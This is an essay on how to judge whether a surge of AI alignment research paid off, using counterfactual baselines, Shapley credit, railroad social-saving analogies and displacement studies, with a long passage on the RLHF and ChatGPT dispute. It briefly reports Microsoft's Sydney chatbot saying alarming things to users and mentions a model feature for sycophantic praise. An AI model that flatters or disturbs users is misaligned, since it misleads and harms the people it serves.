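# Judging an alignment research surge in hindsight: counterfactuals and opportunity cost

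## What a research surge is and what it means to say that it paid off

AI alignment research is the study of how to get an AI system to do what its user wants it to do. Alignment concerns a system's aims, not its ability or its morals. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* points out that an aligned system could be too weak to carry out a request, and that it could also serve a criminal faithfully. Researchers disagree about which line of work is most likely to succeed, and occasionally many of them move to the same one within a year or two. This is a research surge, a rapid rise in the number of researchers working on one direction, well above the growth of the field. A list of the papers that came out of a surge is not enough to judge whether it was worth having.

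The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, the wider field to which alignment belongs, and another 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. A curve fitted to the technical numbers rises by 21% a year. These figures are rough, because the author made an intuitive guess for each known organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that past figures had all been revised upward, and inferred that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% higher than the present count, or 900 to 1,200.

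Company staff are especially hard to count. The post gives a total of 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. Its broader count included people doing security work, bug bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts. The three larger companies said this count was still too low, but gave no numbers of their own. If the technical field has between 600 and 1,200 people, a research direction that draws in 50 of them takes up about 4% to 8% of the field.

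### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering vectors

One alignment surge, from 2023 to 2025, centred on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which record the activity of its artificial neurons. Researchers had hoped to find neurons that each stood for one concept, but mostly they did not. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

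Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who knows this dictionary can read the activity (2, 1, 1) as one part cat and one part chair, but they would learn very little from neuron 1 alone.

An SAE is a second, smaller network that has to learn such a dictionary from the activity alone. It takes a list z of d numbers and turns it into a much longer list h, with one entry for each item in the dictionary:

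h = ReLU(zW₁ + b₁)

Here W₁ and b₁ are numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A second step tries to rebuild the original activity from h:

ẑ = hW₂ + b₂

Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in the copy. The right-hand term adds up the entries of h, so training favours a list in which nearly all entries are zero. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, the copy loses information, and if it is too low, too many items are active at once for a person to interpret. Researchers then look at which texts activate an item and give it a name. Shu and colleagues recount that one item in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to "sycophantic praise".

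A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect just one property. Astral Codex Ten describes the simplest recipe, using a model with three neurons. Researchers run many texts about cats through the model and average its activity, which comes to, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). To test a new text, they compare its activity with that average, for instance by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores about 0.67 and (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so a cut-off between the two gives a cat detector. The detector is only as good as its examples, and it may miss cats in contexts the examples don't cover.

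A steering vector uses the same kind of direction to change behaviour. Researchers add the direction to a model's activity, or subtract it, while the model runs. Adding the cat direction to (0.1, 0.9, 0) gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.35), and the output should shift towards cats. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) classes probes and steering vectors as lightweight tools, in contrast with reverse-engineering a model completely. Both tools require a person to choose the concept beforehand. SAEs appealed to researchers because they were meant to list everything in the model, including concepts nobody had thought to look for.

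### Recognising a surge

A research direction gains people when the whole field grows, so an evaluator has to subtract that growth to measure a surge. Suppose 20 people work on a direction while the field grows by 21% a year. After two years, we would expect the direction to have about 29 people. If it has 80, the surge is the roughly 51 people that field growth doesn't explain.

Headcounts by research direction are scarce. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, a yearly catalogue that sorts the field's output into about 70 research agendas, has a *Sparse Coding* entry that covers work on SAEs and estimates 50 to 100 full-time people for the year to November 2025. The catalogue's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* page lists 44 papers under sparse coding, a little over a fifth of all its entries. It lists 15 under activation engineering (which includes steering vectors), 11 under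 the monitoring of concepts and 3 under causal abstractions, an attempt to match a network to a high-level description of what it computes.

This shows concentration in one year. Identifying a surge requires counts made the same way over several years, which are harder to find. According to Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the catalogue had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while the field grew by around 20% a year. At that rate, 300 links would have grown to 360 in a year. The compilers say they also looked harder. A direction whose listed papers doubled between the last two editions may therefore have shrunk as a share of the field. Shares are thus safer to compare than raw counts, although the compilers also redrew their categories between editions, which affects shares too.

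A surge can also be measured by its funding, and cancer research, an older field, has better records of this. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), by the sociologist Joan Fujimura, describes how American cancer researchers rushed into the study of oncogenes, the cancer genes that certain normal genes can turn into. The National Institutes of Health funded 54 oncogene projects with $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 projects with $103.2 million in 1987, an increase to twelve times the projects and nearly nineteen times the money in four years. These figures may overstate the growth, because the agency only created the category in 1983, and some of the projects counted under it may have been work already going on under another label.

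Fellowship projects may give an earlier signal than any of these because they show where new researchers are training. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects advertised by four AI safety fellowships and labelled them by theme, treating each project as a bet on a research direction.

### How surges start

Fujimura defines a bandwagon as large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations committing their resources to one approach to a problem. In her account, the oncogene bandwagon began because its founders offered a package of a theory of cancer and standard laboratory techniques for testing it. Proof that the approach was right played little part. The package gave other scientists "doable" problems, her term for projects likely to yield something publishable within the life of a grant. Such projects mattered a great deal to people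 whose careers depended on publications, and one virologist told her that funders would turn away anybody who expected no progress within five years. Early joiners then made it easier for others to join, and by 1984, she says, researchers were joining mainly because it was a bandwagon.

A surge of this kind can happen without anyone planning it, but some surges are helped by a steering programme, meaning a grant call, prize, fellowship or similar effort to move researchers towards a chosen direction. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one such programme awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. Fellowships usually leave researchers a wider choice of topics. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists mechanistic interpretability,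 the attempt to reverse-engineer models, as one of several areas open to fellows in a four-month programme. In the United States the programme pays each fellow $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. At those rates a researcher-year, one person's full-time research for one year, costs about $380,000, excluding mentors' time.

A programme's deadline can also influence which research directions people pursue. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship lists seven priority areas, which is a broad range. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), it runs for less than five months and expects each fellow to produce a paper, benchmark, dataset or similar output by the end. If Fujimura is right about doable problems, these terms favour directions that already have working tools and open questions that fit the time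 available, whether or not the organisers prefer them.

### Three questions about results

People who disagree about whether a research surge paid off are often answering different questions. Some ask whether it produced results, others whether it produced more than would have come anyway, and others whether it produced more than the same people would have produced elsewhere.

An invented example shows how widely the answers can differ. Suppose 60 people work on a direction for one year of a surge and produce 12 useful results. Assume also that evaluators can count the results and agree that all are worth the same, though in practice they can do neither. The surge clearly produced something, as 60 capable people nearly always will. Without the surge, 20 people would have worked on the direction and produced 8 results. The surge therefore added 4 results and used 40 extra researcher-years.

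Now suppose that 30 of those 40 people would otherwise have worked on other alignment problems, where five researcher-years yield one result. The field gave up 6 results to gain 4, so the surge did not pay off, even though the answer to both of the easier questions was yes. If only 15 people had come from other alignment problems and the other 25 were new to the field, the field would have given up 3 results to gain 4, a net gain of one. The direction's own publications would be the same in both cases.

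To determine whether a surge paid off, an evaluator must compare it with the other available uses of its people, money and computing power. The evaluator must also estimate which results would have come anyway, and that estimate depends on the alternative history chosen as a baseline.

The same figures illustrate crowding, in which so many people work on one direction that an added researcher contributes much less than the earlier ones did. The 20 people who would have been there anyway produced 0.4 results each, and the 40 who joined them added 0.1 each. The average over all 60 is 0.2, the same as the rate on the other problems, so an evaluator who compared averages would conclude that the surge had not reduced the total number of results.

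### Herding or critical mass

On one reading, a surge is wasteful herding. People join because others have joined, so the size of the crowd is weak evidence that the direction is good, and latecomers study questions that have already been well covered. American Scientist's *Academically Correct Biological Science* makes this complaint about molecular biology as a whole, suggesting that the field may be making as little conceptual progress per investigator as any science ever actively pursued. This measure is harsh, because progress per investigator can fall while total progress rises, and a funder might reasonably care more about the total. Still, a fall in progress per investigator is what we would expect from crowding.

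The opposite view is that a hard problem needs a critical mass of researchers, which a field never reaches if it spreads its people evenly. A surge builds shared tools and brings in enough people to check one another's work. Fujimura's case gives this some support, since standard techniques spared each new laboratory much trial and error. In the discussion under *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one participant cites the Human Genome Project, with roughly 3,000 researchers at about 20 major centres, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, with about 2,000, as signs that a few thousand focused people can solve a major technical problem. The figures are approximate and came from a chatbot's web search. A bigger difficulty is that both projects had an agreed goal and work that could be divided up in advance, which a new alignment direction usually lacks. Small teams have also done very well.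 The Mint column notes that roughly a dozen people at DeepMind did most of the protein-folding work behind a Nobel Prize.

The two readings disagree about how much an added researcher contributes. The herding reading is more plausible if the sixtieth person adds less than the twentieth did. But if twenty people would have made no progress because they lacked tools that sixty could build, the invented case above supports the other reading. The answer may well differ between research directions, so an evaluator needs evidence about the particular surge, and there are three main ways to get it.

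One can estimate what the neglected directions, those with few researchers during the surge, would have produced with more researchers. This means taking the output of the few people who did work on them, judging how it would have changed with additional researcher-years, and comparing the total with what the surge added. This method addresses the deciding question directly, but it requires estimating the results of work that nobody did.

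Tracing reliance works backward from later results that people value. The evaluator asks which earlier findings each result used, rather than just cited, and whether those findings came from the surge. By this method, a small research direction that everybody builds on looks better than one with hundreds of papers that little later work depends on.

One can also compare how long a surge and a smaller effort take to reach a decisive result, which is a finding, positive or negative, that settles whether a direction deserves further large investment. By this standard, a surge with a negative result can still pay off if the result comes early. Sixty people who reach a decisive result in eighteen months use 90 researcher-years, while fifteen people who take four years use 60. The larger group uses 30 more researcher-years but gets the answer two and a half years sooner, which is worthwhile if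 other researchers would have spent those years building on a method that does not work.

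## The counterfactual: what would have happened without the surge

To judge a surge, an evaluator compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the surge. A surge could have failed to occur in many ways, so the evaluator has to choose one as the baseline. Two evaluators who agree on every fact about a surge may still disagree about its worth because they chose different baselines.

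### Four baselines

In the invented surge described earlier, 40 people joined the 20 already there and raised the year's output from 8 useful results to 12. Thirty of the joiners would otherwise have worked on other alignment problems, where five researcher-years yield one result. We also assume that a smaller surge, to 40 people in total, would have raised output to 11 results, and that the full surge two years later would have added 7 results instead of 4 because better tools would have existed.

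| Baseline | Question | The surge compared with this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No surge: 20 people stay and the others do what they would have done anyway | Was the surge worth having? | 4 results gained, 6 lost |
| A smaller surge, to 40 people | Was it too large? | 1 gained, 3 lost |
| The same surge two years later | Did it come too early? | 4 results two years sooner, but 3 fewer in the end |
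| The same people spread over several directions | Were they working on the right things? | 4 gained, 8 lost |

The comparison with a smaller surge assumes that three-quarters of the last 20 joiners, like joiners in general, would otherwise have worked on alignment. It shows that the net loss of 2 results came entirely from the last 20, because the first 20 added 3 results and led the field to lose 3 others. Someone who compared the surge only with no surge might conclude that the grant call behind it should never have gone out, even though a call half the size would have done no harm.

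The last baseline is the harshest because it keeps all 40 joiners in alignment, working on other problems, when 10 of them would have been outside the field without the surge. That is a fair standard for a funder who was paying their salaries and could have paid for something else, but less fair to a fellowship whose applicants would have gone into another line of work if they couldn't study the fashionable topic. This baseline also needs an estimate of the opportunity cost, which is what the other directions would have yielded. The example assumes a value for it.

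### Acceleration and existence

In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Charles Darwin an essay that set out natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for about twenty years without publishing. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. If Darwin had taken up another subject, biologists would still have had natural selection from Wallace, but they might have waited longer for the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*.

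Multiple discovery suggests that removing one discoverer, or one crowd of them, usually delays a result and seldom prevents it. If so, a surge has an acceleration effect, meaning that the result arrives sooner, but not an existence effect, meaning that the result would never have arrived without it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) says that the main effect of anything in most of science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano led early work on it at OpenAI.) Lists of multiple discoveries can't establish this by themselves, though, because they leave out results that only one person found and results that nobody found.

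Suppose a result saves other researchers five researcher-years of work annually for twenty years, until it becomes obsolete. Its total value is 100 researcher-years. If another group would have found it two years later, the surge contributed only the first two years of savings, or 10 researcher-years. An evaluator who credits the surge with all 100 overstates its contribution tenfold.

When there is a deadline, getting a result sooner can matter as much as getting it at all. If a company trains a dangerous system next year, a safety method that arrives the year after won't help with that system, even if the method was inevitable. How much sooner a surge produces a result depends partly on who else wants it. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), an essay about how alignment research sped up AI development, argued that companies will eventually solve the safety problems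 that get in the way of their products. On this view, solving one of these problems early makes little difference, and researchers have more effect on problems that companies have no reason to notice. Another commenter replied that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to work on it, but not obvious enough for the world to wait for a solution. In that case, early work still has some value.

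### When two groups would each have succeeded

A result is overdetermined when each of two groups would have found it alone. Suppose groups A and B both work on a problem whose solution is worth 12 points. The natural way to credit a group is by its marginal credit, which is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that group. Without A, B would have solved the problem, so A's marginal credit is zero, and B's is zero for the same reason. The credits sum to zero even though the solution is worth 12 points. If we instead give each group full credit for what it could have done alone, the credits sum to 24.

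The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the total exactly. Imagine the groups arriving one at a time, credit each with whatever it adds on arrival, and take the average over every possible order. For group i in a set N of n groups:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of groups that excludes i, |S| is the number of groups in S, and v(S) is what those groups would achieve without the rest. In the example, whichever group arrives first adds 12 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 6.

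The method also works when the overlap is partial. Suppose A alone would achieve 10, B alone 6, and the two together 12. If A arrives first, it adds 10 and B adds 2. If B arrives first, each adds 6. The averages are 8 for A and 4 for B, which sum to 12. Their marginal credits are 6 and 2, which leave 4 points unassigned.

Shapley values are good for sharing out praise or a prize, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular group should have had its grant. For that decision, the marginal figure is what matters, as long as the other group would have carried on. If the funders of A and B each withdraw because they expect the other group to do the work, all 12 points are lost, so an evaluator also has to ask what would have happened if both groups had stopped. The Shapley value also depends on which groups are included. Adding a third group that could have solved the first problem alone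 reduces A's share from 6 to 4, although A's work is unchanged.

### From a programme to a surge

A steering programme affects results only through the people it moves, so judging it requires two counterfactuals: who would have joined without the programme, and what results would have appeared without the surge. Suppose a grant call preceded the invented surge, but 30 of the 40 joiners would have come anyway. The call moved the other 10. At the joiners' average of 0.1 results each, they added one result, or less if they arrived last, when crowding was worst. The call's annual report could still overstate its effect by listing all 12 results.

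Scientific prizes provide good evidence on the first link because they draw attention to a topic on a known date. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) covers 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It links each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, giving 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. It matches each of these to five topics in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way, year by year, for the ten years before the prize. The topics were matched on six measures: papers, citations, the citation impact of the topic's leading scientists, and the numbers of continuing scientists, new entrants and stars of the discipline.

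They then followed both groups for ten years after the prize and measured the gap in year t as

Δₜ = log(Yₜ) − log(Ỹₜ)

where Yₜ is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹₜ is the average for its matches. A gap of zero means that the prize made no visible difference. After ten years Δ for papers was 0.335, and because e^0.335 is about 1.40, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches. They also had 37% more new entrants, 47% more star scientists and 55% more continuing scientists. The gap opened in the year after the prize. It was far from universal, since only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

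Jin and colleagues report a statistical link between prizes and later growth, and do not claim that the prizes cause it. Matching topics on ten years of past growth removes much of the obvious bias, but a prize committee may recognise that a topic is about to grow before any count shows it. Prizes for recent research were followed by the largest growth, which we would expect whether prizes attract researchers or committees are good at predicting growth. Prizes may also affect the comparison topics. If two topics have 100 researchers each and a prize draws 10 people from one to the other, the gap between them becomes 22%, although the prizewinning topic has grown by only 10%. The researchers found no abnormal growth in the matched topics after the prize year, so large losses to the prizewinning topics are unlikely, but smaller ones could still inflate the result.

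Funding does not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could look up grants from the National Institutes of Health for 2,853 of the topics. Prizewinning topics had received no more of this funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards, yet they grew faster. So a topic can surge without extra grants, though extra grants might still produce a surge. Jin and colleagues also cite Myers (2020), who found that funding has only a weak effect on whether scientists change direction. An evaluator should be slow to assume that everyone funded by a grant call changed direction because of it.

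About 46% of the new entrants to prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time. This bears on displacement because it suggests that more than half had previously worked on something else.

### From a surge to its results

The study of prizes counts papers and people, and a topic can gain plenty of both without learning much. For the second link an evaluator has to say what researchers would have used in place of the surge's results and how much worse off they would have been. Economic history has a famous model of how to do this. In the 1960s Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railroads, which most historians had considered indispensable. He named the alternative, mainly boats and wagons, and put a price on it. The "social saving" from railroads is

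SS = (P₀ − P₁) × T₁

where P₀ is the price of moving a unit of freight by the alternative, P₁ is the price by rail, and T₁ is the amount that the railroads actually carried. For agricultural freight, Fogel's estimate came to less than 3% of the national product. Railroads were useful, he concluded, but the American economy could have grown nearly as much without them.

Suppose railroads carry 100 million tons at $5 a ton and boats would charge $8. The social saving is $300 million. Fogel treated such a figure as an upper bound, because customers facing the higher price would ship less and avoid some of the cost. If they shipped only 60 million tons, they would pay an extra $180 million and lose perhaps $60 million of benefit from the 40 million tons they no longer sent. The true loss would be $240 million.

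The main objection is that this reasoning covers only freight. NYU's *Spotlight* on the economist Martin Rotemberg explains that the reasoning assumes the marginal value of everything else in the economy is about equal to its marginal cost. When firms charge a markup or cannot borrow enough to expand, additional output is worth more to society than it costs, so cheap transport brings a gain that doesn't appear in freight bills. Suppose each of the 40 million missing tons would have allowed production worth $4 more than its cost. The loss then rises by $160 million to $400 million, well above the supposed maximum, and it is larger still if customers cut back more.

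In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) later worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 64%. This figure isn't directly comparable to Fogel's percentage, which is a share of all national output. They also estimated that building more canals would have made up 13% of the loss, or improving country roads 20%, so with either one land values would still have fallen by more than half. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, argue that the gains from railroads were larger still if you include the factories they helped to expand.

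For a research surge, the equivalent of the freight bill is the extra work of getting the same answers with the next best method. If a surge's tool takes a researcher one week to apply, the older method takes three, and researchers use the tool 200 times, the tool saves 400 weeks, or about eight researcher-years. The objection to Fogel applies even more strongly here. Researchers publish their tools for free, so a tool's value to the people who build on it may have little to do with what anyone paid. Some projects would never have started if each test had taken three weeks, so eight researcher-years is not an upper bound. Fogel's approach is still worth copying because he stated the alternative and what it would have cost, so his critics could say exactly which assumption they rejected.

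### Contingent or inevitable

Estimating what others would have found raises an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Inevitabilists hold that any successful investigation of a subject would eventually reach roughly the results we have. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, for example, thought that intelligent aliens would arrive at the same physics as ours. Contingentists hold that an equally successful science could have had different content. In *Constructing Quarks* (1984), Andrew Pickering argued that high-energy physics did not have to end up with quarks, because physicists' choices of theory and experimental technique supported one another, and other choices could have done so too. James Cushing similarly argued that David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which makes the same predictions as the standard one, could have become the standard version if events had happened in a different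 order.

An inevitabilist thinks somebody would have found the same results without the surge, so evaluating it mostly means estimating how much later. A contingentist would say that the results might never have been found. Without the surge, researchers might have settled on other tools, trained their students in them and asked questions that the present field never thought of. An evaluator who takes this view has to compare the whole actual research programme with a hypothetical one, and should also consider whether the surge did harm by making its own methods standard and shutting others out.

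Ian Hacking, who set out the dispute in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), suggested that which questions scientists ask may be contingent even if the answer to a clearly asked question is not. For example, any competent group that tested whether a particular linear probe detects lies in a particular model better than chance would get the same answer. It is much less certain that a field would come to think of a model's activity as a dictionary of separate concepts. An evaluator can therefore reasonably treat a surge's narrow, checkable findings as accelerated, while leaving open whether the field would ever have adopted the surge's general approach without it.

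Multiple discovery suggests that a result was inevitable, but only if the discoverers worked independently. Two groups with the same teachers, software and reading list may reach the same result because of what they share. This possibility matters for RLHF.

### The dispute over RLHF

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users two months later. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF, a method that people worried about AI risk had done much to develop. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Critics say that this work by alignment researchers made chatbots good enough to sell and set off a race between companies. Whether they are right depends on what ChatGPT would have been like without RLHF.

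Christiano thinks ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversation. He gives more weight to its conversational design, its ease of use and its release at a time when the public had not noticed how far language models had come. As evidence, he points to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which was trained on the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. In the comparisons he had seen, the difference between them was real but modest. Commenters pointed out that the two models may also have differed in their underlying data and in other training methods, so this was not a clean test of RLHF.

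Ngo replies with a result from InstructGPT, the RLHF-trained model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the people it had hired to rate answers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. RLHF is hard to call a minor convenience if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size. But this argument depends on whether the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. Ngo adds in brackets that it had, though the passage he quotes calls it only GPT-3. If it had not, the comparison measures the combined benefit of supervised learning and RLHF, because InstructGPT had both, and is weak evidence about Christiano's claim.

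The InstructGPT result has a second difficulty. Ngo notes Beth Barnes's objection that OpenAI had trained the small model to please these same raters, so their preference probably exaggerates how much better the small model was. He at first said this made little difference to his argument, but when a commenter pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

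Ngo's other evidence includes Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which did not use RLHF and said some alarming things to its users. A commenter under Christiano's post had already suggested that Microsoft trained it badly even by the standards of supervised learning, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not. Ngo also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who said of the company's own chatbot Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis is well informed, but he was comparing RLHF with a raw model, not with a well-made supervised one. To settle the technical question, somebody would have to train the same base model both ways, with equal care and expense, and let new users compare the results. Nobody in the exchange cites such an experiment, and even one would not show how many people would have signed up for the supervised version.

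Christiano's second defence is that other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway, which makes the baseline the same work at a later date. The three organisations that had ChatGPT-like systems in 2022 were closely related, so they are weaker evidence of independent discovery than they seem. Geoffrey Irving worked on RLHF at OpenAI and then led the development of Sparrow at DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano in the comments, said he would be more impressed by RLHF teams without such connections. Ngo makes the related point that researchers at each company could say somebody else would build these systems if they did not, when that somebody else was likely to be another group of safety-minded researchers giving the same excuse. This is the overdetermined case with a harm instead of a benefit. Each group's marginal responsibility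 may be close to zero even if all of them together made a large difference.

Habryka and Christiano put numbers on their disagreement. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had increased investment in AI by about $10 billion. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the increase 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that an increase of that size might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by one or two weeks. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks, while Habryka put it at 8 to 16. These are guesses, but they narrowed the dispute from whether RLHF was to blame to how much sooner AGI might arrive.

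Ngo doubts that anyone can make this kind of estimate reliably. When Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, asked him to weigh the benefits of alignment research as well as its harms, he answered that this would require counterfactuals we cannot evaluate. He thinks appeals to such counterfactuals are part of why the field has not examined itself, and he would like it to treat them as rationalisation by default. One commenter agreed that counterfactual reasoning is hard and often self-serving but saw no good alternative. Ngo's own argument also relies on a counterfactual, because calling ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in AI's history implies that AI would have progressed more slowly without it.

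Ngo says that alignment researchers tended to "pessimise" their goals, or bring about the opposite of what they intended. Other commenters asked which counterfactual he had in mind. One took him to mean that the researchers did worse than if they had done nothing, and thought this was probably false. Another agreed that the field had not made alignment worse than if it had never existed, but found it plausible that the field had done worse than if it had taken an obvious alternative, such as staying out of AI companies and not working on capabilities.

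## Opportunity cost: estimating what neglected directions would have produced

The opportunity cost of a surge is the value of the best other use of the people, money and computing power it absorbed. If ten researchers leave one alignment problem to join a surge in another, the opportunity cost is what they would have found by staying, or by moving to a third problem if that would have been more valuable. Their salaries don't measure this, because a researcher paid $100,000 a year may be giving up work worth far more than that or almost nothing.

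As in the invented surge of 60 people, the opportunity cost depends heavily on how many joiners came from other alignment problems (displacement) and how many were new to the field. New entrants take only money, mentoring and computing power from the rest of alignment research, though the world loses the work they would otherwise have done, such as physics.

### A surge between two directions

Suppose alignment has only two directions. Before the surge, 20 people work on A and 30 on B. Two years later, 100 work on A and 20 on B, because ten people have moved across from B and 70 newcomers have joined A. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that n people produce

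output = v × ln(n)

where v stands for how much the direction is worth. Each doubling of staff adds the same amount, about 0.69v, whether it is from 10 to 20 people or from 50 to 100. One more person adds roughly v/n, so the hundredth person contributes about a fifth of what the twentieth did. This is a simple way to represent crowding. Let a be the worth of A and b the worth of B.

If the newcomers would have come into alignment anyway, and the 120 people would have ended up evenly divided, each direction would have had 60. The surge gave A 40 more than that and left B with 40 fewer:

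gain in A = a × ln(100/60) ≈ 0.51a

loss in B = b × ln(60/20) ≈ 1.10b

The surge pays only if A is worth more than about 2.15 times as much as B. If the newcomers would not have come at all, A would have stayed at 20 and B at 30:

gain in A = a × ln(100/20) ≈ 1.61a

loss in B = b × ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41b

Now A needs to be worth only about a quarter as much as B. The actual headcounts are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who knows how many people worked on each direction each year still can't tell whether A had to be worth twice as much as B or a quarter as much. In the first case the surge displaced 40 people, but only ten of them had ever worked on B. The other 30 would have joined B without the surge, so a list of departures would not include them.

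Most real surges probably fall in between. If half of the 70 newcomers would have come anyway, and the resulting 85 people had split evenly, the break-even figure would be about 0.88.

An even split is only one alternative, and usually not the best. With logarithmic returns, the best division assigns people to each direction in proportion to its worth, so 100 and 20 is ideal only if A is worth five times as much as B. If A is worth three times as much, the surge beats the even split, but 90 and 30 would have been better still. The surge still achieves about five-sixths of the improvement over the even split that the best division would have brought, so a surge into the better direction can be too large without doing much harm.

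### If a direction needs a critical mass

The calculation so far assumes that a small group always produces something. But some directions may produce nothing until the group reaches a threshold size. The table shows how much A must be worth, as a multiple of B, under different assumptions about returns. The thresholds apply to both directions, and above them output follows the same logarithmic curve as before.

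| Returns | Newcomers would have come (60 and 60) | Newcomers would not have come (20 and 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.15 | 0.25 |
| Square root of the number of people | 1.45 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic, but nothing below 25 people | 8.0 | 0.74 |
| Logarithmic, but nothing below 40 people | 8.0 | Any worth at all |
| Logarithmic, but nothing below 70 people | Any worth at all | Any worth at all |

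Replacing the logarithm with a square root, which makes crowding set in more slowly, changes the answer much less than changing the assumption about whether the newcomers would have come anyway. A minimum number of people needed for a direction to produce anything can change the answer completely. If that minimum is 40, both directions would have produced results under an even split, so the surge deprived the field of everything that 60 people would have produced on B. If it is 70, an even split would have left both groups too small, and the surge was the only way to get any results.

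People who favour concentration often appeal to critical mass, but the argument works only if they can say roughly how many people a direction needs. If such a threshold justifies a surge in A, the same surge may have left B too small to function. In the row for 25 people, B had 30 researchers and lost ten, which ended its output.

### Measuring displacement

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a very large research surge, and several groups have tried to measure what it displaced. Riccaboni and Verginer (2022), in *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research*, analysed 3.6 million biomedical papers published in 2019 and 2020, using about 28,000 standard subject terms from the database PubMed. They gave each term i a score for how closely it was related to COVID-19:

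σᵢ = |Mᵢ ∩ C| / |Mᵢ|

Here Mᵢ is the set of papers with that term since January 2020, and C is the set of papers with a COVID-19 term. Ageusia, the loss of taste, scored about 0.96 because nearly every paper about it that year also concerned COVID-19. They then compared related and unrelated terms before and after January 2020. In its simplest form, the model is

Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂G + β₃PG

where Y is a topic's output, P is 1 once the pandemic has begun and 0 before, and G is 1 for related topics and 0 for the others. The term β₃ measures the extra growth of the related topics, and β₁ the change in the unrelated ones.

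Output on related terms rose 6.5-fold on average, while output on unrelated terms fell by 10 to 12%. The fall was 16 to 19% when papers were weighted by their journal's citation rate, and publications from clinical trials fell by 24%. These losses are large, but they don't show that the surge was a mistake, since it also helped produce vaccines in record time.

The method measures the surge better than the displacement. It compares the growth of the related topics with that of the unrelated ones, but it can compare the unrelated ones only with their own past, so β₁ includes everything else that disrupted research in 2020. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020), a survey of about 4,500 lead researchers in the United States and Europe in April 2020, found a sharp average fall in time spent on research, which is not displacement by COVID-19 research.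 The fall was largest in laboratory fields, and having a young child at home was associated with a fall of similar size.

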